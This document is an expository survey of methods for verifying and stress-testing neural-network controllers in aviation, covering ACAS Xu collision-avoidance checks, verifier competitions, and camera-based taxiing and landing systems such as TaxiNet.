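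In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties that the networks should have, along with Reluplex, a program for checking them. Each property gives a range for every input and a condition on the scores. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the own aircraft, when both are moving at 960 feet per second or more. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score in this case, so the network must advise a turn. Property 4 sets the same condition for an intruder that is ahead and flying more slowly in the same direction. Properties 1 and 2 concern a slow intruder more than ten miles away. Property 1 requires the score of "clear of conflict" to stay below a limit, and Property 2 requires that it not be the highest of the five. The other six properties require or forbid particular advisories. Property 7, for example, forbids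 strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically, whatever the other inputs are.

Researchers usually check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the others on a single network, which makes 186 checks.

### Intervals and splits

A verifier tries to show that no input within the given ranges breaks the condition. The simplest method pushes the ranges through the network one neuron at a time. Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and the output

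y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose. One neuron reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1, but the intervals don't record that the two neurons share an input.

The verifier gets a better bound by splitting the inputs at zero. If x is zero or more, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs x, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the verifier has proved that y never exceeds 1.

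A neuron is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative, so n undecided neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. A sum of n copies of the small network, each with its own input, shows how a verifier can end up going through exponentially many cases. The true maximum of the sum is n, while the interval bound is 2n. Splitting one input at zero lowers the bound by 1 in both of the resulting cases. A verifier that relies on intervals therefore can't prove the true maximum until it has split every input, which takes 2ⁿ cases. Ten copies need 1,024 cases and thirty need more than a billion.

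An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, each either active or inactive, so a check could face up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Narrow input ranges fix the state of many neurons, so most checks involve far fewer. But Das and Mohalik (2021) note in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, which makes it very unlikely that any method is fast on every network.

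### From Reluplex to bound propagation

To split neurons as rarely as possible, Reluplex extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. It let neurons' values temporarily break the ReLU rule, repaired them one by one, and split a neuron into two cases only when the repairs kept failing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original verification times on ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and that some checks never finished. VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems with hardware of equal cost.

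The best tools in the contest now combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that the bounds on a neuron still depend on the network's inputs. Between −1 and 1, the line (x + 1)/2 never falls below ReLU(x), and the line (1 − x)/2 never falls below ReLU(−x). Adding them gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel, and the verifier gets the exact bound without splitting anything. It could deal with the thirty copies just as easily.

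Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so any of these can serve as the lower line. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in both 2025 and 2026, adjusts such choices by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible, and does the arithmetic on a graphics processor.

In deeper networks the straight lines are often too loose to prove the property. Branch and bound then splits one undecided neuron into two cases, computes new bounds for both, discards any case in which the bounds prove the property, and repeats the process on the rest. The number of splits still grows exponentially in the worst case, but a good bound can rule out a case after a few splits, avoiding all the splits that would have followed. When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons.

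### Why verifiers search before they prove

Searching before proving requires especially little computation for a single network, because running an ACAS Xu network on one input takes less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

The usual first step is a gradient attack. Because the weights are known, the tool can calculate how a small change in each input would affect the scores. It moves the input a little in the direction that brings the scores closest to a violation, pulls it back if it leaves the permitted ranges, and repeats. Other tools sample inputs instead. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such verifier, NNV, which tries a fixed number of simulated inputs and begins its reachability analysis only if none violates the property.

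SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 contest, shows how much the quick step achieves. It runs a gradient attack, tries bound propagation without splitting, and then stops. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of the 47 violations but proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold. Across the contest's regular track, it found 85 per cent as many violations as α,β-CROWN but produced only 27 per cent as many proofs. Most of a verifier's effort therefore goes into proving properties that hold.

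People can also conclude too much from a search that finds no violation. SobolBox, another entrant, samples a network's inputs, optimises from the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it found. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. SobolBox made no mistakes on ACAS Xu, where it reported that 115 properties held, but it gave two wrong answers on 21 problems with image-generating networks.

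### A search directed by the property

Das and Mohalik designed a search that adapts to its own results. Their tool, FFN, never looks at the weights or gradients of a network and only needs to run it. It works as follows:

1. FFN reads the property and chooses a score to push up or down. To violate property 2, for instance, it tries to raise the score of "clear of conflict".
2. It draws 150 random inputs from the permitted ranges, runs the network on each, and stops if one violates the property.
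3. Otherwise it sorts the samples by the chosen score and picks one of the best. It also picks one of the five inputs at random, such as distance, and narrows the range of that input until the poor samples fall outside it.
4. It draws new samples from the narrower ranges and continues until it finds a violation, every range is narrower than a millionth, or 60 seconds have passed.

Their small example has two inputs, x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, and the output must stay below 15. The first three samples are (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4), with outputs of 8, 14 and 13. Because (6, 4) has the highest output, FFN raises the lower limit of x₁, first to 5 and then to 6, which excludes the other two samples. The remaining inputs include (6, 5), whose output of 16 violates the property.

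FFN learns from failed tests only by narrowing the ranges, guided by the best samples so far. It chooses the score to push before running any test, and it samples evenly within the remaining ranges. It doesn't train a model or carry anything over from one network to the next. Narrowing can also discard the only violations. If a run finds no violation, FFN starts again with a different random seed.

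Das and Mohalik ran FFN on all ten properties and all 45 networks, which took about four and a half hours. Where they could compare results with nnenum, a verifier that can also prove properties, FFN found a violation in every case that nnenum had classified as unsafe. FFN was usually much faster. For property 2 on one network, it took half a second, while nnenum took 50 seconds and Neurify, another verifier, took 6. It was slower in a few cases, such as property 8, where it took 5 seconds and nnenum took a tenth of a second.

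The evidence that learning made the difference is weaker. Das and Mohalik list 43 cases in which FFN succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs. In 25 of them, FFN used fewer than 150 samples on average, so it typically finished before it had narrowed its search at all. For properties 3 and 4, the first random input already violated the property. Learning could have mattered in the hard cases, such as one that took about 70,000 samples, but they compared FFN with verifiers and not with plain random sampling. FFN also found a violation of property 7, which allows every possible input and so has the largest space to search, but that property isn't among the 43 cases.

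Das and Mohalik also report that 43 of the 45 networks violate property 2, but that count is probably too high. The 2026 competition counted 47 violations across all 186 checks, and Das and Mohalik count eight violations of the other properties, which leaves 39 for property 2. Most of the violations concern property 2 on either count, and they are not very alarming, because they mean that a network ranks "do nothing" last, and so orders a turn, when a slow intruder is more than ten miles away.

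### Working backwards from the collision

Satisfying a property can likewise reveal little about whether the system is safe. In the situations that property 3 covers, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet away they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the own aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. If the two are at the same altitude, there will be a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises. Determining whether the system is safe requires tracing the effects of its advice over the whole encounter.

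Bak and Tran did this under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the own aircraft obeys each advisory instantly and exactly, and the sensors are perfect. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just beyond the range of the networks. It counts as a failure if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

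Bak and Tran worked backwards from the set of collisions to see whether any encounter could lead to one, because that set is much smaller than the region of possible starts that a forward computation would have to cover. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, so the network could receive only a finite number of inputs. A computer could then run the network on every input, and they didn't need to analyse its neurons.

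They first divided the collision states into boxes. Rounding positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 boxes, counting the possible previous advisories and whether the aircraft were changing their vertical separation. For each box, the program computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier. For a fixed rate of turn, the motion is linear in their model, so a matrix gives this earlier set exactly.

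Not all of those earlier states are possible, because the networks must also have advised the turn that leads to the box. The program therefore runs the relevant networks on every rounded state in the earlier set, keeps only the states that produce that advisory, and goes back another second from those. If no states are left, no path leads to the box. If the program reaches a state more than 60,760 feet out, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

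Such a path belongs to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran ran the original networks, without rounding, from the same starting point. If no collision occurred, they halved one of the rounding steps and tried again. They proved that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

Finding a collision that also happened without rounding usually took less than a minute. In one, the intruder approaches a slow own aircraft from outside the system's range, and the network orders a turn as soon as it can, but too late. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. More worrying is a tail chase in which the own aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In a third case, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision.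 At that moment the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π, a tiny change in actual direction but a jump from one end of the network's input range to the other.

None of this contradicts the property checks. The networks satisfy 139 of the 186, and those proofs are about single outputs.

### A limited proof, and random simulation

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore tried again with a finer grid and the own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The program proved the rounded system safe at these speeds, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed at speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and further refinement revealed a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

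The proof does not apply to the original networks, which may behave differently between grid points. It would apply to an aircraft that rounded its measurements before using the networks. Bak and Tran think rounding could be attractive for certification, and point out that a system with rounding behaves like a large lookup table, which is what the networks had replaced.

Their model also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close the distance between them by 2,400 feet in that second, more than twice the width of the collision zone, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets. This limitation doesn't affect the collisions they found, because in those cases the aircraft are too close at the moment of the check.

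For comparison, Bak and Tran simulated encounters with random starting conditions in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When vertical separation was changing, they found about one collision in every 14 batches. The random collisions also came from a narrow range of situations. In 150 million level encounters, the own aircraft never collided at more than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward analysis found a level collision at 882 feet per second. A learned test agent like the one Lee and colleagues used on the airliner version might have done better than random sampling, but Bak and Tran did not try one.

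### How large a network tools can verify

Reluplex could not finish all the ACAS Xu checks in days. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, three tools solved all 186. The contest had grown to 13 tools and 30 sets of problems, from seven ranked tools and 25 sets in 2025. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the best tool on each set, where "solved" means either proving the property or finding a violation:

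| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
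| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |

In 2020, Corso and colleagues considered networks with millions of parameters generally too large for verifiers. That is no longer generally true, but a network's size only partly determines how hard it is to verify. The image generators are the largest networks in the table and among the easiest to verify, because each has only five inputs and the properties let those inputs vary only slightly. For the contest's largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, some properties allow only one pixel to change.

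Results also depend on how the problems are selected. Kaulen built a contest set that was meant to be hard. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, and about 5 per cent were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. He built the set partly from those, and the best tool solved 38 of its 60 problems.

### Closed loops are still small

Verifying a controller together with the system it controls is harder, because the output of one step becomes the input of the next. Forward reachability tools usually overestimate the set of reachable states slightly at each step. If this error widens the set by an extra 5 per cent every second, the set is more than 2,000 times too wide after 159 seconds, the length of the longest ACAS Xu collision described above. Bak and Tran wrote in 2022 that forward methods had verified the ACAS Xu closed loop only for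 particular scenarios with small sets of starting states.

An earlier proof for a related system, Horizontal CAS, took 227 processor-hours with smaller networks and both speeds fixed. Bak and Tran fixed the same speeds, used the larger ACAS Xu networks, and finished their proof for the rounded system in about a minute.

Such problems have a yearly contest too, as a category of ARCH-COMP, a competition that also compares reachability tools for nonlinear systems. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's usual task as one in which a neural network controls a plant that obeys differential equations.

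VNN-COMP approaches closed loops differently, with a problem set called cersyve. Each network combines a controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate, a learned function that marks out a set of states. The verifier has to prove that every state in the set is safe and that one step of the loop from any of them stays in the set. The guarantee then covers unlimited time, as with a theorem prover's invariant. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the properties in six and finding violations in the other six. The systems have only two to six state variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

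### Mistakes in the verifiers

A program that implements a sound verification method can still be unsound. VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools in the regular track received penalties. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, nnenum had 58, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955.

These counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample, so they overstate how often tools declared an unsafe network safe. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second overall, received no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

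Rounding causes a subtler problem. Properties are statements about exact numbers, but computers round, so a score just above a limit in one program may be just below it in another. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a violation, and both counted as correct. The 2026 organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted ranges. They still allowed an error of 0.0001 in the output, but no longer used counterexamples that relied on this allowance as evidence against a tool that had claimed a proof.

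Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a claim that a property holds has no such simple check. If every tool made the same mistake, the contest results would not reveal it. Some problem sets are designed to expose such errors. One consists of 100 networks translated from logic puzzles with known answers, and another contains deliberately hidden violations that gradient attacks tend to miss. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to supply proofs with their answers.

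## TaxiNet: a camera-based taxiing system tested and verified

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead, and the network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A simple controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

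The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers, each with a known range. Boeing's network takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour picture, or 216,000 numbers, and nobody can say exactly which pictures it will receive. Researchers have therefore either searched for failures in a flight simulator or replaced the camera with something simple enough to reason about.

Research on TaxiNet has used two different networks. Boeing's has 24 layers. A group at Stanford University trained a much smaller one for the same job, with only 32 ReLU neurons, so that a verifier could handle it. Results about one network don't apply to the other.

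### How a misreading moves the aircraft

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the steering rule for the Stanford network as

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where φ is the steering angle in degrees, p the distance from the centreline in metres and θ the heading error in degrees. The aircraft, a Cessna 208B, taxis at 5 m/s and has 5 metres between its front and back wheels, so its heading changes by about φ degrees per second. If it is 2 metres right of the line and pointing 5 degrees further right, the rule gives −3.7 degrees, and the aircraft starts turning back.

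The rule uses the network's estimates, since nothing else on board measures p and θ. If the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far right, the aircraft settles 2 metres left of the line. A constant heading error of 10 degrees shifts its path by 5.9 metres, more than half the distance to the runway's edge. Errors that change between pictures do much less harm, because they partly cancel.

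### Why nobody can list the realistic images

Verification requires specifying which inputs the proof should cover. For a taxiing aircraft, these are all the pictures the camera might take, including ones with tyre marks, puddles or a low sun. Katz and colleagues point out that specifying them would mean defining every image "in pixel space" that looks like a runway. No formula does this, and although people recognise runways easily, they can't state their rule as inequalities about pixels.

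A proof covering every possible combination of pixel values would fail because of pictures that no camera will ever take. Nearly all combinations look like television static, and the network's output for static can be almost anything. There would also be far too many cases to check. The Stanford network's input is a picture shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and just splitting each pixel's range in half would give 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

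Many researchers have settled for proving local robustness, which means that if no pixel in one real picture changes by more than a small amount δ, the output changes by no more than ε. Such a proof covers faint noise on that picture, but not a shadow across the runway, which changes many pixels by a lot. Like the property checks on ACAS Xu, it also covers only a single output.

### A test agent that alters the picture

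In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained the small Stanford network and then tried to make it steer the aircraft off the pavement. In 400 ordinary runs in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

Julian and colleagues then applied adaptive stress testing, as Lee and colleagues had to ACAS X, with changes to the picture as the disturbances. A test agent that had to choose 128 pixel changes every second would face far too many options, so they let it choose only a strength δ and a direction, left or right. Within the search, the neural-network verifier Marabou was used to find the change of at most δ per pixel that would push the steering furthest in that direction. Marabou can only determine whether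 a steering change of a given size is possible, so the program ran it repeatedly with different sizes to narrow down the largest one.

With tree search and a single strength, the agent found no failure at δ = 0.027 but found one at 0.028, which took 26 steps. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so 0.028 is less than 3 per cent of the range. At 0.04 the agent made the aircraft leave the taxiway in 11 steps just by pushing left every time. At 0.035 a constant push was too weak, but the agent found that it could steer the aircraft right first and then swing it hard left, a failure that a person would probably not have thought of.

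Deep reinforcement learning also found failures at 0.035. It took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 for tree search, but produced a policy that works from many starting positions. It found a more likely failure than tree search when the agent could choose among six options, but a less likely one when the agent had two.

For comparison, Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with 5,000 random image changes per step and kept the most effective one. The aircraft then never strayed more than 5 metres. The comparison is good evidence for using the verifier but not for using learning, because both versions used tree search.

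The failures occurred because the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. When Julian and colleagues replayed the agent's policy from other points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in a gap.

The likelihoods are less convincing. The method scores a disturbance by its strength alone, so a pattern that Marabou computed to do the most harm gets the same likelihood as any other pattern of the same strength. The failure of 5,000 random tries suggests that random noise almost never produces such a pattern, so the "most likely" failures are probably much rarer than their scores imply.

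### Searching over weather, time and place

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested Boeing's larger network by changing the scene instead of the pixels. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates tests, runs them in a simulator and scores each run with a robustness value. They described the scenes in Scenic, a programming language whose programs define probability distributions over scenes. Each scene combined a time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six cloud types, an amount of rain compatible with those clouds, and the aircraft's starting position and heading.

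Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many tests began up to 8 metres away, Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within that distance and required it to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and left the runway altogether in 9.1 per cent.

Plots of the robustness value against each parameter showed several causes of poor performance. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines, the aircraft veered off completely. More surprisingly, the network also performed poorly at two or three in the afternoon under a clear sky, when the runway was easy to see. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved through the picture at those hours. When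 they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations in performance disappeared.

They also reran the failed cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors caused all the failures.

The shadow runs used a Halton sampler, which spreads test points evenly and, like random sampling, doesn't learn. People found the causes of the failures by looking at graphs. Nearly half of all random runs failed, so a learned search was hardly necessary.

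One search in the study did learn. It used a cross-entropy sampler, which draws a batch of tests, shifts its probabilities towards those that scored worst, and repeats. Fremont and colleagues ran it on a retrained network that failed less often. After about 1,200 runs, it was placing 79 per cent of its tests between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, compared with 10 per cent for the original program. That stretch includes the intersection, which the sampler had no prior information about.

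To retrain the network, they drew new sets of images from Scenic programs, each the same size as the original training set:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Random scenes, with extra from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

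Most of the improvement came from more varied images. Extra pictures of the intersection improved performance there, but the aircraft still tended to stray several metres, and the network got worse on the rest of the runway.

Adding failures to an existing training set did not help. Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on random scenes and enlarged its training set by a fifth. When they added more random scenes, the network met the requirement in 85 per cent of runs. Adding images from the cross-entropy sampler's failure distribution left the figure unchanged at 82 per cent, and adding only images of the intersection lowered it to 73 per cent. Evidently, a search can find a real weakness and still not produce good training data.

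### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues returned to the small Stanford network and proved that it keeps the aircraft on the runway. For the proof, they replaced the camera with a second neural network.

They trained this network as part of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes pictures and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the training pictures. Both improve until the generated pictures are hard to tell from the training ones. Here the generator received the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that let it vary details such as where the centreline dashes fall. The training pictures were 10,000 X-Plane images from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

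The generator's output is a picture, which is what the steering network takes as input. Joining the two gives a single network that takes four numbers and returns a steering angle. Each of the four has a known range, so existing verification methods apply:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to compute the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause.
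3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could be in after the next step.
4. Mark the cells beyond the runway's edge as failures and work backwards. A cell is safe if no chain of possible steps leads from it to a failure.

The proof succeeded for every starting position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. It was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge pointing outwards, probably because it has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also proved that from anywhere on the runway, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a narrow region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. Step 2 allows any generated picture at any moment, so these guarantees hold for every sequence of generated pictures.

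This required simplifying the system. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the colour pictures were reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels and that a smaller network replaced the original generator, which it imitates. The joined network was later used in a test problem for verifiers, described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

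### How well the generated pictures match

Katz and colleagues proved that the steering network keeps the aircraft on the runway, but only for images that the generator can produce. Julian's agent drove the aircraft off the runway with the same network by altering the images, so the two results are compatible. The proof also doesn't cover the causes of failure that Fremont and colleagues found for Boeing's network. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, and the generator, which was trained on one short stretch of runway, presumably can't produce images of a runway intersection.

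To measure how much the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the closest picture it can make to each training picture. They defined distance as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. In the worst match for their chosen generator, the angle of the edge line was slightly off. Using the same measure, they also found that a generator they rejected could draw only the gaps between dashes. In simulations from nine starting positions, the aircraft followed similar paths with X-Plane pictures and with generated ones.

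These checks are useful for comparing generators, but they don't close the gap. Katz and colleagues measured the distances on the pictures they had trained the generator on, so the result could be too favourable. Those pictures also came from a simulator. Even a small distance doesn't guarantee similar steering. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 gives a distance of only 0.32, and Julian's agent needed no more than that at each step to drive the aircraft off. The agent made the worst possible changes, and a generator's errors are unlikely to line up so badly, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

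The choice of pictures also involved human judgement. After the first verification results, Katz and colleagues found that the generator often produced flawed pictures when its two extra numbers were near their limits. They narrowed both ranges from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36 per cent of the possible combinations. By their measure, this made the generator only slightly worse. The correction is reasonable, but it means the proof covers only the pictures the designers considered realistic.

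*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a better check. It replaces the camera with a world model, a learned model of what the system will see, and tests it on images not used in training. It also compares the perception network's outputs on real and generated frames, which matters more for safety than how alike the frames look. However, the plot shows only the median and the middle half of the outputs, and an extreme output is more likely to cause an accident. The researchers checked their model on taxiing but ran the verification only on a car's emergency braking. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses world models without randomness for reachability analysis.

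### Error rates in place of the camera

Another approach leaves images out of the analysis and uses the rate at which the network misreads them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this to Boeing's network. They divided the distance from the centreline into five bands and the heading into three, then ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions. It chose the correct distance band for 62 per cent of the images and the correct heading band for 70 per cent. When the aircraft was pointing straight, the network read its heading as straight 67.5 per cent of the time, left 30.4 per cent and right 2.1 per cent.

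These rates replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, which also contains a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then computes the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centreline) or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, and PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to answer a 30-step query.

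If the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight, the published error rates give a 27 per cent chance that the controller orders an unnecessary right turn, which moves the aircraft one band to the right and points it right. The chance of a second right turn, which breaks the heading limit, is then 3.7 per cent. So about one run in a hundred fails in this way within two moves. The model is very coarse, since a single command swings the aircraft through a whole heading band, so these figures shouldn't be read as accident rates for a real aircraft.

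Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime guard, which uses rules extracted from the network's inner neurons to detect when the network is likely to be wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it enters a safe state. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and the network was more accurate on those. With the guard, the chance of the two-turn failure above falls to about 0.4 per cent.

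The result depends on the images being representative, an assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues state. The Markov chain also draws each error independently of the last, whereas the failures that Fremont and colleagues found can persist. A shadow stays in view for minutes, and the same misreading can repeat until the aircraft is well off the line. Taking another picture helps little if the sun is still in the same place. Estimating separate error rates for each lighting condition would be one remedy, but it would require many more images.

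The model also assigns zero probability to errors that were never observed, even though they may only be rare. The network did not place the aircraft on the right for any of the 398 images taken from the far left band, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.75 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to account for limited data by computing confidence intervals, but they again left out the transitions they had never observed, and the calculation could not get beyond four steps within two hours. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) studied TaxiNet again, with the same division into bands.

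### Deriving what the network has to get right

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the same researchers, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, left the camera and network out of the model and instead computed which estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Their program starts with a controller that may receive any estimates, finds every sequence that leads to an error, and removes those sequences. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety.

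Some of the network's errors are harmless. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, it stays safe for the moment even if the network reports that it is in the centre and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight. Engineers can use rules about which errors are acceptable as test requirements, and these are easier to meet than a demand for exact answers. Boeing was using such rules to help decide what to require of the network.

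Proving that the network meets the assumption would again require a definition of realistic images, and Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a proof infeasible. They suggest instead using a runtime monitor that checks the estimates against the assumption and aborts when a forbidden sequence begins. PRISM verified that the model with this monitor never reaches an error.

That guarantee doesn't depend on the network, because the monitor works out where the aircraft must be. It begins with the known starting position and uses each estimate to calculate what the controller will do and where the aircraft will go according to the model. The smallest version has seven states, one for each safe combination of position and heading. As with dead reckoning at sea, errors build up, and the monitor won't detect drift caused by wind or a worn tyre.

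It also interrupts the aircraft too often. The probability of an abort tends towards 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. A taxiing aircraft can stop and wait for help, but an abort is riskier for an aircraft about to touch down.

### Perception contracts and landing

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed perception contracts, which combine a condition on the perception system's estimates with data about its actual errors. For each true position of the aircraft, a contract gives a set of estimates that the perception system may return. The whole system is safe if the real estimates always fall within this set and the aircraft stays safe whichever of them the controller receives. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph, so that a driver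 can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the limit.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a camera-based landing system. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown and must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. Their program samples images under different lighting and fits a typical estimate for each position, with a margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of the errors. A reachability tool then computes where the aircraft could go. If part of that region lies outside the corridor, the program splits the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and tries again.

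After 12 rounds, the proof succeeded for one set of starting positions and a reduced range of lighting. The conditions the program had dropped included one with normal daylight and the sun at an angle where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the markings. For another set of starting positions, the program returned a counterexample, a combination of positions and lighting in which the aircraft failed in all 30 simulations.

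The proof's weak point is its first condition, that every estimate falls within the contract. Only 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates did. In 30 simulated landings under the permitted lighting, 98.6 per cent complied, which still left about 14 violations per landing. All 30 landings were safe, although one left the region that the reachability tool had computed. The evidence that the real perception code is safe therefore comes as much from these simulations as from the proof, and 30 safe landings are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. The method was better at separating good lighting conditions from bad. In ten simulations under lighting that the program had excluded, the aircraft left the corridor eight times.

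Li and colleagues acknowledge that the contract holds only while the images in use resemble the sampled ones. A geometric model of the camera avoids this dependence because it calculates where the runway's lines should appear in the image. Li and colleagues describe earlier landing work with such models as giving strong guarantees but needing expert effort for each application. Geometry also can't easily predict glare or worn paint. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) brings geometry into the generative model, with the aim of building an estimator that is correct from the start.

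Most of this evidence comes from simulators. In early 2024, according to Nautilus, the company Sierra Nevada was testing Mitra's guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft later that year. *FalconWing* (2025) reports ten landing trials of a very light indoor aircraft with a learned, camera-based controller. The researchers replayed each trial in simulation from the same starting point. In these simulations, the controller landed all ten times, on average 37 centimetres from the centreline, compared with 15 centimetres for a controller given the aircraft's true position. The researchers did not prove that the controller is safe, but replaying real flights is a direct way to check whether a simulator can be trusted.

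## Neural controllers trained on counterexamples until a verifier accepts them

Researchers studying ACAS X and TaxiNet mostly started with a finished controller and tried to prove it safe or make it fail. Control engineers have also searched for failures and attempted proofs during training, using the counterexamples they find as training data.

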